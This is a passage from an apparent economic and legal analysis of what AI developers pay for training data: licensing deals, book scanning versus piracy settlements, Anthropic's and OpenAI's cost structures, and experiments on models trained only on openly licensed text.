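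Reddit's bargaining power comes from its ability to restrict access to its site. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit planned to start testing a logged-in-only version of the site in late 2026, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it. Companies won't pay much for pages they can copy for free, so Reddit could probably charge more if the change worked.

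### Who buys

OpenAI is the most active buyer on Jia and colleagues' list, with 24 of the 73 entries. Google has six, Perplexity has three, and the buyer is unknown in eight. Four entries are lawsuits rather than deals, including those by *The New York Times* against OpenAI and by news publishers against Cohere. Without the lawsuits, OpenAI has 22 of 69 entries, almost a third.

Start-ups licensed data in about fifteen of the 69 deals. They include the image generator Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and OpenEvidence, which licensed medical journals from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of these start-ups need one kind of data for a specialised product. Mistral, which licensed news from Agence France-Presse in 2025, is the only one whose main business is building general-purpose language models.

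Almost nothing is known about what start-ups pay. Among these fifteen deals, only Perplexity's $25 million agreement with Yelp has a public price. The evidence about larger buyers suggests that sellers charge a flat fee regardless of the buyer's size. Google and OpenAI reportedly each pay Reddit $60 million a year, although Google's 2024 revenue was around a hundred times OpenAI's. The fee was 1.7% of OpenAI's revenue of about $3.5 billion and less than 0.1% of Google's. Shutterstock's deals with Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI also fall in the same range.

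Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had an 8.7% stake in Reddit, as Robison (2024) reported three months before the deal. But if OpenAI really pays the same as Google, his stake didn't get it a discount.

A newcomer buying the same data at the same prices would pay Reddit $60 million, News Corp $50 million, Wiley $44 million and Shutterstock $25 million. The first-year total would be $179 million, assuming the Wiley and Shutterstock sums each cover a single year. That is about a third of all the money Mistral had raised by March 2024 and more than half of what AI21 had raised. Sellers may offer smaller firms better terms. By 2025, Reddit wanted "dynamic pricing" in its next deals with Google and OpenAI, according to a report cited by Sherwood News. A small firm could pay less if the price varied with how much a developer used the data.

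Anthropic isn't among the buyers on the list. Sag counts it among the companies that have signed deals with news organisations and other content owners, so the list may have missed some deals. Either way, Anthropic built some of the world's most capable models without becoming a prominent buyer of licences, although it spent many millions of dollars on printed books.

### Exclusive deals, marketplaces and resale

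The public deals so far give little support to Peukert's prediction that large developers would use exclusive contracts to keep data from their rivals. Shutterstock has sold data to at least seven companies, including Meta, NVIDIA and LG. Wiley has sold to Amazon's cloud business, Perplexity, a start-up called Potato and the unnamed technology company. Reddit, Stack Overflow and the Associated Press have each sold to both Google and OpenAI.

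In the earlier example based on Schmalensee's model, the owner of data that nobody could do without earned most by selling to one buyer. These owners chose to sell to several, which suggests that their data isn't essential in that sense. Publishers with only one customer on Jia and colleagues' list are harder to assess, because they may have others. News Corp appears there once, as a seller to OpenAI, but its subsidiary HarperCollins sold to Microsoft. Jia and colleagues didn't record whether contracts were exclusive, and even a non-exclusive contract can give one buyer earlier access or better terms.

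A non-exclusive deal doesn't guarantee that a small firm can get a similar one, but several start-ups are trying to make licensing easier. Created by Humans licenses books for AI training, one at a time or in batches. Human Native AI runs a marketplace where publishers and developers can find each other, and TollBit lets websites charge the automated programs that visit them. Calliope Networks bundles text and video and pays owners a share of revenue. Stratton writes that Created by Humans, Human Native AI and Calliope particularly want to arrange licences for smaller developers.

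None of these firms is known to have a frontier AI developer as a customer, and their prices are mostly private. They also tend to represent owners who want to sell and would gain from a high price. For example, Barcott, who calls the HarperCollins deal proof of a thriving market, has signed up his own books with Created by Humans.

Reddit has sued SerpApi, accusing it of scraping Reddit's content and selling it to Perplexity for training. In July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. If the accusation is true, Perplexity, a much smaller company than Google, found it easier to buy Reddit's text from a scraper than from Reddit. If Reddit wins, buying from scrapers will still be cheaper but much riskier.

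### Who gets paid, and which deals are missing

The people who wrote the text rarely get any of the money. Jia and colleagues found that only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with creators, and Reddit paid its users nothing. The only public figure for a creator's share is HarperCollins's $2,500 a book.

The paper's total for the disclosed amounts is $677.3 million. It includes all five years of the News Corp deal, which makes up 37% of the total, but only one year of Google's payments to Reddit, so it doesn't measure annual spending. It also includes only the lowest figure wherever a source gives a range, and it leaves out deals without a public price.

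The deals with public prices are probably larger than average. Listed companies tend to tell investors about contracts big enough to affect profits, while a small publisher has no reason to announce a $20,000 licence. The HarperCollins price, by contrast, became known because the company needed authors' consent and the Authors Guild made the terms public. If HarperCollins had owned the training rights outright, the price might have stayed private.

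Refusals to license data are also missing from the public record, unless they end in court, as the refusal Ross received did. Nobody keeps a list of the start-ups that asked Reddit or News Corp for a quote and couldn't pay it, so the disclosed deals can't show how many newcomers high prices have kept out.

Stratton suspects that developers also hide some licences, for the same legal reason that they prefer the word "access". Jia and colleagues say they left out confidential terms even where they knew them, and they expect their list to be skewed towards large, American and English-language deals.

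### Could licences cover everything a model needs?

Sag thinks licensing will never supply enough text for a frontier model. Any one book or post adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so negotiating a license for it isn't worth the cost. Developers can therefore deal only with the few companies that control large collections. Some of the biggest collections already belong to large technology companies. Nobody manages the rights to most of what's on the web.

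Sag's comparison with *The New York Times* is a little unfair, because no one would train a model on a single newspaper, and the paper also has an archive. But even if the *Times* had published 47 million tokens every year since it was founded in 1851, the total would be about 8 billion, or 0.06% of what Meta used for Llama 3. Sag compares such licences to cherries on a sundae. They may be worth paying for, but they supply only a small part of the data a model needs.

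The publishers' lawyers, Stratton and Smith, reply that Sag is answering the wrong question. They argue only that developers should license professional work, and set aside blog posts and product reviews. The number of contracts needed to license professional work looks manageable. The Association of American Publishers has around 110 members, and a single publisher may be able to license more than 100,000 titles. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, has negotiated AI agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers.

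Stratton also cites figures on big news companies' share of the web. Fifteen of them publish between 10% and 13% of the pages in WebText, a dataset OpenAI built for an early model, and in two public imitations of it. The figures come from Ziff Davis, which is one of the fifteen and sells content. They support Sag's argument about as well as Stratton's, because a developer that signed contracts with all fifteen would still have no licence for at least 86% of the pages.

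The two sides mostly agree that a developer could license a large share of professional writing, but that those contracts would leave out most of the web. If all 110 publishers had 100,000 titles each, which is far too generous an assumption, they would supply 11 million books and 1.1 trillion tokens, about 7% of Llama 3's training data. A law that required licences only for professional work would therefore affect developers very differently from one that required them for everything.

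Stratton is less convincing on cost. His evidence that developers can afford licences is that OpenAI was worth $157 billion in October 2024 and that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion. He also quotes Anthropic's comment to the Copyright Office that "only the most highly resourced entities" could manage the licensing process, and counts this as an admission that big companies can pay. He is right, but a process that only those companies can manage is what people mean when they call licensing a barrier to entry. Stratton dismisses the concern about start-ups as unconvincing and doesn't estimate what a start-up would have to pay.

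At the HarperCollins price, a three-year licence would cost $500 million for 100,000 titles from one publisher and $55 billion for the 11 million hypothetical books. Even at a tenth of that price, one large publisher's list would cost $50 million, and a developer would have to pay again when the licence expired.

The best argument that a newcomer could afford training data is one Stratton takes from Meta. Meta told the Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable", meaning that a model works about as well without any particular source as long as the whole collection is large and varied. If so, a start-up could ignore the expensive publishers and buy from whoever charges least. Jia and colleagues worry that owners of interchangeable text may have to undercut each other. That would make training licences cheaper for everyone, but it wouldn't do much to help a developer whose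 chatbot users want today's *Wall Street Journal*.

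## How data costs compare with the rest of a frontier budget

A newcomer that bought Reddit's posts, News Corp's articles, Wiley's academic works and Shutterstock's images at their reported prices would pay about $179 million in its first year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile, puts the company's computing spending at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly $179 million every 40 hours. Licences on this scale are a minor expense for a leading developer but can exceed all of a smaller developer's other spending.

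### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

The best current figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, and from an amendment a week later that added the third quarter. Total operating costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The nine-month total below is revenue plus the operating loss, both from Sacra.

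| Anthropic, 2026 | First nine months | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $18.8 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Everything else | $15.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Total operating costs | $34.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Computing as a share of the total | 55% | 56% |

"Everything else" covers staff, marketing, lawyers and data, as well as a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The reported figures don't list data separately, so Anthropic's data bill for the nine months could in principle be anything up to $13.7 billion, though sellers' prices suggest it was a small fraction of that.

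Staff costs are also missing, but Anthropic's published results allow an estimate of one part, stock-based pay. Its adjusted profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash donations, was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue, while the unadjusted result was a loss of $567 million. Subtracting the donation charge from the $3.1 billion gap leaves about $1.1 billion of stock-based pay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so this comes to around $200,000 each for the quarter, before salary. Stock-based pay alone therefore cost more in one quarter than the $179 million basket of licences would cost in six years.

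Anthropic may lose more money by reserving computing capacity too late than it spends on data. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on a donation charge and on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. If the short-term contracts cost a fifth more, which is a guess, Anthropic paid about $830 million extra in three months because it had not reserved the capacity earlier.

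Anthropic's $1.5 billion piracy settlement equals up to 12% of its 2025 costs, although the company is paying it in instalments. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*) on revenue of $4.6 billion (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so its costs were at least $12.6 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI's audited financial statement for 2025, which leaked through the writer Ed Zitron and which the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, though some of that money may have paid for things other than computing.

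OpenAI's known licences are a small part of its $34 billion in costs. News Corp gets about $50 million a year and Reddit reportedly gets $60 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report another $16 million a year for the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith. Shutterstock gets up to $50 million, which brings the total to at most $176 million, or 0.5% of OpenAI's costs. If OpenAI has another twenty deals averaging $20 million a year, which seems like a high estimate, the share rises to 1.7%.

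The cash cost is lower still, because News Corp takes part of its payment in credits for OpenAI's models. A newcomer can't pay that way if publishers don't want its product yet.

These percentages have two weaknesses. First, some spending on data is counted under other headings. An engineer who filters web pages is counted as a staff cost, and using one model to write training text for another is counted as a computing cost. Second, neither company reports computing for training separately from computing for answering customers' questions. The latter grows with sales, so a firm with no customers doesn't need it, but the firm does need data before it can sell anything. Data's share of the cost of entering the market must therefore be larger than its share of Anthropic's total budget, perhaps much larger.

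### Expert-written data

Developers increasingly pay specialists to write problems, model answers and grading guides for post-training. They also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and software scores the result. The only firm figure here is the $450 million in annual recurring revenue of Mercor, which connects developers with experts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say such firms typically charge an hourly rate for the expert plus a markup for finding people and checking their work.

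If a single developer had bought everything Mercor sold, it would have paid the equivalent of 1.3% of OpenAI's 2025 costs, or 0.6% of Anthropic's costs at its third-quarter pace of $70 billion a year. The true figure for a leading laboratory could be higher, because it may also buy from Mercor's competitors, such as Scale AI, or employ experts directly.

Expert writing is very expensive per token. Suppose a specialist earns $50 an hour and produces 300 finished words an hour. A million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would then cost $125,000, while licensing the same amount of text from HarperCollins costs roughly $16,700 a year. At $125,000 per million tokens, $450 million would buy 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.02% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Expert writing therefore can't replace the web in pretraining, but post-training needs far less text.

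Copyright law, including how courts treat scraping and piracy, has little effect on the cost of expert work, because a developer that commissions a set of chemistry problems can get the rights in the same contract. If expert work becomes the main difference between good and mediocre models, the rules on acquiring existing text will matter less to who can compete. Small firms will still have to pay as much as Google for an hour of an expert's time.

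### What buying and scanning costs, and what it can't reach

Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, but he gave no exact figure. At $100 a book, even two million books would have cost $200 million, which a judge would probably have described differently. A price between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars a book fits his wording better.

Destroying the books helps keep the price down, because once a contractor cuts off the binding, a machine can feed the loose sheets through a scanner and nobody has to turn pages by hand. A cautious estimate is $30 a book, combining Deven Desai's average price of $20 with an assumed $10 for cutting, scanning and converting the images to text. The earlier examples in which a used copy and its scan cost $10 together are at the cheap end.

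The average price a newcomer paid per book would rise as its collection grew. Popular novels are easy to find second-hand, but an academic monograph with a print run of 400 may cost $150, if anyone is selling it at all.

The bigger limit is that developers can buy and scan only text sold in print. Most of the web, including forum posts, software code and product reviews, has never existed on paper. Subscribers to databases such as Westlaw get access under a contract that may forbid copying, and they never own a copy they could cut up and scan. Many newer journals and some novels appear only in electronic form, usually on similar terms. A developer could buy a newspaper's print edition for a few dollars and scan it, but Alsup ruled only on books and didn't address showing readers summaries of that day's articles.

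Books are also a small part of a model's training data. At 100,000 tokens each, 500,000 books contain 50 billion tokens, a third of one per cent of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. Matching that total would take 150 million books.

### 500,000 books by each route

Half a million is close to the number of books in the Anthropic settlement, which makes it a convenient size for comparing the routes.

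| Route | Cost per book | Cost of 500,000 books | What the developer has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning | $30 | $15 million | Files it can keep |
| Piracy, then a settlement like Anthropic's | $3,000 | $1.5 billion | No books, since it must destroy the files |
| Licence at the HarperCollins price | $5,000 | $2.5 billion | Permission for three years |

Scraping isn't a realistic fourth row, because most books still in copyright aren't on the open web except as pirated copies.

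Buying and scanning the books costs a hundredth as much as the settlement, so the guess about scanning costs hardly matters. Even if every title were rare and cost $200 to buy and scan, the total would be $100 million, a fifteenth of the settlement.

The comparison with piracy is less certain if the developer might never have to pay. At $3,000 a book, piracy has the lower expected cost only if the chance of paying is below 1%. At the $214 that Anthropic paid per downloaded file, 500,000 files would cost $107 million, and piracy would have the lower expected cost if the chance of paying were below 14%.

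Whether licensing costs less than piracy depends on the discount a developer gets and how long it uses the books. A discount of more than 40% on the HarperCollins price would make the licence cheaper than the settlement, and a buyer of 500,000 titles could reasonably expect a discount. But a developer that still wanted the books after nine years would have paid for three licence terms, or $7.5 billion at full price.

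A licence could cost less than scanning, but only if publishers cut their price sharply and appeals courts started to doubt Alsup's ruling. If the price fell by 90%, to $250 million for the whole collection, the licence would have the lower expected cost once the risk of a $1.5 billion bill for the scanned library exceeded about 16%. At the full HarperCollins price of $2.5 billion, scanning is cheaper even if the developer is certain to be sued afterwards and to pay $3,000 a book, which would bring its total cost to $1.515 billion.

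Buying and scanning is the cheapest lawful route at almost any plausible prices, as long as it remains lawful. A developer worried about Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory might still pay for licences.

### What it would cost to pay the writers

The computer scientists Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel (2025) put a far higher value on training data. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, they estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the training sets of 64 large language models released between 2016 and 2024. They compared this with the cost of training each model, which they calculated using a method from the research group Epoch AI that adds up depreciated hardware, energy and, for a few models, engineers' pay.

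Kandpal and Raffel use deliberately low estimates of writing time and pay. They assume that everyone types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those rates, a 70,000-word novel takes 1.6 days of nonstop typing and costs $150. They note that their own paper would have taken about two hours at that speed but actually took considerably longer.

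Even so, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model, and between 10 and 1,000 times as much for most. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. DeepSeek-V3's ratio was that high partly because DeepSeek spent so little on training. Kandpal and Raffel also compared data costs with the annual revenues of ten developers, and found that the data would have cost more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them and more than all of it for three.

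The same method puts the cost of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens at about $24 billion, if a token is three quarters of a word. That is more than sixty times Anthropic's 2024 revenue, which Parekh reports was $386 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, and at that rate $24 billion was a little over four months of revenue. Kandpal and Raffel concluded that only the wealthiest organisations could afford to pay writers even at these rates. That is still true, but Anthropic has since become one of those organisations, while a newcomer is no closer to being able to afford it.

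Their figure is a replacement cost, meaning what a developer would spend to produce an equally useful collection from scratch, not a prediction of what sellers would charge. A novelist has already written her novel, mostly for other reasons. Letting a developer copy it takes no further work and doesn't stop her from selling it to readers or other developers. The least she might accept therefore depends on the sales she expects to lose, not on how long she spent writing. The most a developer will pay depends on how much the book improves its model and whether another book would do as well.

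Typing a million tokens at $3.85 an hour costs about $1,600. Reddit and HarperCollins did not base their prices on hours of labour, and those prices fall on both sides of this estimate. Google pays Reddit roughly $71 a year for that much text, while HarperCollins charges about $16,000 a year, ten times the typing cost.

Kandpal and Raffel's estimates would be much higher with more realistic labour costs. The fifteenth edition of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing, but their method puts the cost at $85,560. At *Britannica*'s actual cost per word, Llama 3's training set would cost about $9 trillion. No developer would pay that, and developers would train on less text long before the price got that high. Kandpal and Raffel cite a finding that models lose little quality when trained on the same data four times, which would cut the amount of text developers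 needed to buy by three quarters. They also suggest that researchers work out how a developer with a fixed budget should split it between text and computing.

None of this refutes Kandpal and Raffel's main argument, which is about what developers owe rather than what they will pay. As the "should" in their title suggests, they think writers deserve compensation for work that made the models possible. They consider the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post and then gets a raise owes the blogger nothing. They recognise that compulsory payment could leave the field to the richest companies, and suggest royalties as a way to avoid this. If a legislature instead set payments by the labour behind the text, developers would have to pay the replacement cost, which would exceed nearly any newcomer's computing bill.

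### A leading firm, a newcomer and a small firm

How heavily data costs weigh on a budget depends on the size of the buyer, as three example data packages illustrate. The lean package has 500,000 scanned books and $100 million of expert work. The generous one adds the four licences for $179 million and raises expert work to $450 million, as much as all of Mercor's customers together spend with it. The most expensive one replaces the scanned books with HarperCollins-style licences, which cost $833 million a year.

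| Data package | Cost in the first year | Anthropic ($70 billion a year) | Frontier newcomer ($5 billion) | Small firm ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | $115 million | 0.2% | 2% | 58% |
| Generous | $644 million | 0.9% | 13% | 322% |
| Generous, with licensed books | $1.46 billion | 2.1% | 29% | 731% |

Anthropic could buy any of these without changing its plans. For the newcomer, how it acquires books can change its costs by more than $800 million a year, about a sixth of its budget, which is enough to matter to a firm that can barely raise the money for chips.

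The newcomer's $5 billion is the least reliable number in the table. Kandpal and Raffel cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of training a leading model doubles every nine months. At that rate, the $130 million estimated for Gemini Ultra in 2023 grows to about $2.1 billion for 2026. The faster trend cited by Korinek and Vipra gives about $3.8 billion. The rest of the $5 billion is for staff and failed experiments. But both estimates only extend old trends, and they may be far too low. If half of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter went into developing models, it was spending about $20 billion a year on that computing. For a newcomer that had to match this, even the most expensive package would equal only 7% of its computing bill.

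Rivals' budgets don't settle the question either. Google and Meta pay for AI out of much larger businesses, and OpenAI's leaked figures stop at the end of 2025. A young frontier firm may also have to lose money on computing for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2025, about twice its revenue. Investors who accept such losses on computing might accept a few hundred million dollars more for data, or they might already be at their limit.

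All three packages also treat web pages as free, which matters more than any of their other assumptions. Data is cheap compared with computing because developers pay for so little of it. If a developer had to license 15 trillion tokens at the price Google pays for Reddit's archive, it would owe about $1.1 billion a year, before the cost of finding and negotiating with the owners. That would be a small expense for Anthropic but a fifth of the newcomer's budget. At the HarperCollins price, the same text would cost about $250 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's total spending.

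A small firm with an annual budget of $200 million cannot build a frontier model, whatever the data rules are, because that budget would cover less than two days of Anthropic's computing. It can still build a modest product by training a released model further on specialist text. For example, 5,000 medical textbooks would cost $150,000 to buy and scan at the average price, or perhaps $1 million if they were expensive. Licensing them at $5,000 each would cost $25 million, an eighth of the firm's budget.

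## Experiments on models trained without unlicensed data

A developer that can't afford licences and doesn't want a lawsuit can leave legally risky text out of its training data. Strict data rules will hardly affect who can compete if the resulting model is nearly as good, but if it is much worse, a newcomer has to pay for licences, take the legal risk or accept a weaker product. Several research groups have measured the difference by training models on restricted collections and comparing them with models trained on the ordinary web. Most of the test models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than frontier models.

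### The Common Pile and the Comma models

The most thorough test is *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), led partly by Kandpal and Raffel, who also estimated the cost of paying writers by the hour. The team gathered 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. They accepted a text only if it was free of copyright or its owner had let everyone use, change and share it for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use. They also left out anything a language model had written.

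Most of the collection is material that institutions and volunteers give away. It includes software code, patents, research papers, court opinions, Wikipedia, questions and answers from StackExchange, American books published before 1929, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. It contains very little ordinary web text. The team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons mark, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because the mark on a page may apply only to a single photograph. Only 58 gigabytes of this web text remained after cleaning.

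Cleaning cut the collection to 1.8 terabytes, more than a third of which was patents. That is about 460 billion tokens, or 3% of what Meta used for Llama 3. To fill a training run of a trillion tokens, the team repeated many of the better sources six times and used only a quarter of the patents. It trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Comma v0.1-1T, on this mixture, and a second model, Comma v0.1-2T, on two passes through the same mixture.

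The table compares these models with models of the same size that other developers trained on the same number of tokens of web text. It leaves out the weakest rival in each group. The exception is the last row, Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, which shows what a much larger training budget can achieve. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to an everyday scene, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short computer programs. The averages without coding are calculated from the published scores.

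| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average without 2 coding tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 59.9 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 23.1 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
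| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

The shorter Comma run has the highest average in its group, but only because of its coding scores. Without the two coding tests, its average is about a point below those of all four rivals in the table, and the longer run's average is about a point and a half below those of Llama 2 and DeepSeek. These gaps are still small for models trained on so little of the web.

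The Comma models are weakest at everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, the first Comma model trails its rivals in the table by 10 to 15 points, and it also does badly on a test of practical physical knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on training text from personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. Sag thinks nobody can license this kind of text at scale. It was also never printed, so buying printed copies would not help much either.

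Matching Llama 1 and 2 is also a weak test, because both date from 2023 and developers have since become much better at choosing web pages. In a smaller experiment, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on the Comma mixture averaged 40.8, against 43.7 for the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection. It beat the model trained on the Pile, which averaged 39.6. The Pile originally included Books3.

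### How far looser rules close the gap

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Open-sci-ref-0.02*, repeated this kind of comparison with longer training. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of nine collections and averaged the scores on eleven tests.

| Collection | What it contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages, mostly unlicensed | 57% |
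| MixtureVitae | Open and "low-risk" text, plus text written by models | 56% |
| Comma | Openly licensed and public-domain text | 50% |
| Common Corpus (English part) | Openly licensed and public-domain text | 47% |

Common Corpus is about as large as the Common Pile, but it covers more languages and so has much less English. Every other language has even less openly licensed text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schröder et al., 2025) describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about 1% of the number used to train Llama 3.

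MixtureVitae almost closes the gap with only 211 billion tokens. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) describe a "permissive-first" approach that combines openly licensed text with government websites and a large amount of text written by other models, including maths problems, code and worked reasoning. Several of them also worked on the comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, but it shows that MixtureVitae's gains come almost entirely from two of the eleven tests. Training on text that looks like questions and instructions improves scores on both. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64% to 59%.

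MixtureVitae's better score also comes with more legal risk. Nguyen and colleagues accept some web pages because they contain terms such as "CC-BY-SA" and no phrase such as "all rights reserved", and they defend their use of government websites partly as fair use. They also include YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because they couldn't be confident that the copyright holders had chosen the licences. Anyone can attach an open licence to someone else's work, which is known as licence laundering. A start-up that trained on MixtureVitae would face much less legal risk than one that used Library Genesis, but it couldn't promise its customers that every copyright holder had agreed.

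### Honouring websites' refusals

A much weaker rule would let developers use any web page unless its owner objects. Sites object through robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers they turn away, and a growing number now list AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer loses by obeying these files. They took the FineWeb-Edu collection and removed every site that was turning away AI crawlers in January 2025, even if it had allowed them when its pages were collected. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and the other from the filtered one.

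The filtered model averaged 42.8% on ten tests, against 42.5% for the unfiltered model. That lead comes from a single test, and without it the filtered model trails by 0.3 points, so the results are best read as showing no difference. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well took out another 4% of the tokens and left the average at 42.6%. However, these models are very weak. All of them scored about 20% on one test with five options per question, which is what guessing would give, so that test can't show what the missing pages would have taught them.

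Filtering reduced specialist knowledge more. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered data and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from blocked medical sites such as WebMD and the JAMA Network. Adding the medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding blocked news sites, or blocked maths and science sites, made no consistent difference. But the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, while the other two groups held between 1 and 1.5 billion each, so the medical pages may have helped more only because they contained more text.

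Obeying robots.txt still leaves much copyrighted text in the training data, because other sites republish it. The share of documents containing a 50-token passage that also appeared on the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. This probably explains why excluding every news site did so little harm. It also means the experiment can't show what would happen if the articles were removed entirely.

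A site that doesn't block crawlers hasn't necessarily granted a licence. Nearly all the remaining 92% of the tokens are still under copyright, so a developer that honours every refusal still depends on fair use. The experiment does show that a general-purpose developer loses very little by respecting refusals at the level of early 2025. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of models built on this principle by a project led by three of the same researchers. The project removed the pages of sites that now block AI crawlers, including pages collected before the block, and lost a larger share of the English text than of text in other languages.

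### What books and newspapers add

Norway has run the best public test of how professionally published text affects language models. The culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and the National Library had already digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) used this archive, with the agreement of rights holders, in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. They built a basic collection of 40 billion words, with no books or newspapers under publishers' control, and an extended one of 82 billion words that included them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each collection for the same number of steps.

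The extended model scored 6.7% higher on average across 28 tasks in Norwegian. Part of that gain may come from the quantity of data, since the extended collection also had more foreign-language web text and its model repeated its training data less. To separate the effects of each type of work, the team trained the basic model further on one type at a time.

| Added material | Change from the basic model |
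|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.5% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

All these models had about 16% more training than the basic one, so their measured gains over it are probably a little too high. Comparisons among these models are safer. Newspapers alone did about as well as any combination, although they contain half as many words as the books.

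Training on fiction made the model worse on average, which weakens the case for paying novelists according to how much their work improves a model. But the tasks included translation, summarization and general knowledge, and none tested storytelling. The model trained on fiction also wrote more varied prose. These results therefore don't show that novels are useless to a developer who wants to sell a model that writes novels, the use that worried Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey*.

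The benefit nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may already have been trained on so much text that more of it hardly helped, or its training data may have included similar copyrighted material. If the first explanation is right, a newcomer can replace the books with enough ordinary text, whereas under the second the newcomer still benefits from copyrighted books but another company has taken the legal risk. Mistral doesn't disclose its training data in enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

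After the Norwegian team reported its results, some rights holders demanded that the agreements covering their newspapers be reinterpreted, even for newspapers in the basic collection. The team removed about a billion of the 40 billion words and retrained its models. The scores were much the same, even though newspapers as a whole had been the most useful addition.

The same distinction would explain how Meta could call training data highly substitutable and still discuss spending up to $100 million on books. Books can be valuable as a group even if no particular book is, so a newcomer can do without any particular publisher but still needs a large supply of books.

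### Text written by other models

A new developer can train its model on synthetic data, which an existing model generates by writing textbook passages, setting problems with worked answers, or rephrasing web pages. This gives the developer much of the useful content of the books used to train the existing model without copying them. Rephrasing avoids less copying, because the developer still has to copy each page to feed it in.

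The copyright risk of training on synthetic text seems modest but isn't settled. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text because no one has established whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal analysis, argues that AI companies generally don't own their training data, and that even if the selection of a dataset deserves copyright, a model's output is unlikely to count as a derivative of that dataset. An output that repeats a passage from a novel would still be a problem for whoever copies it.

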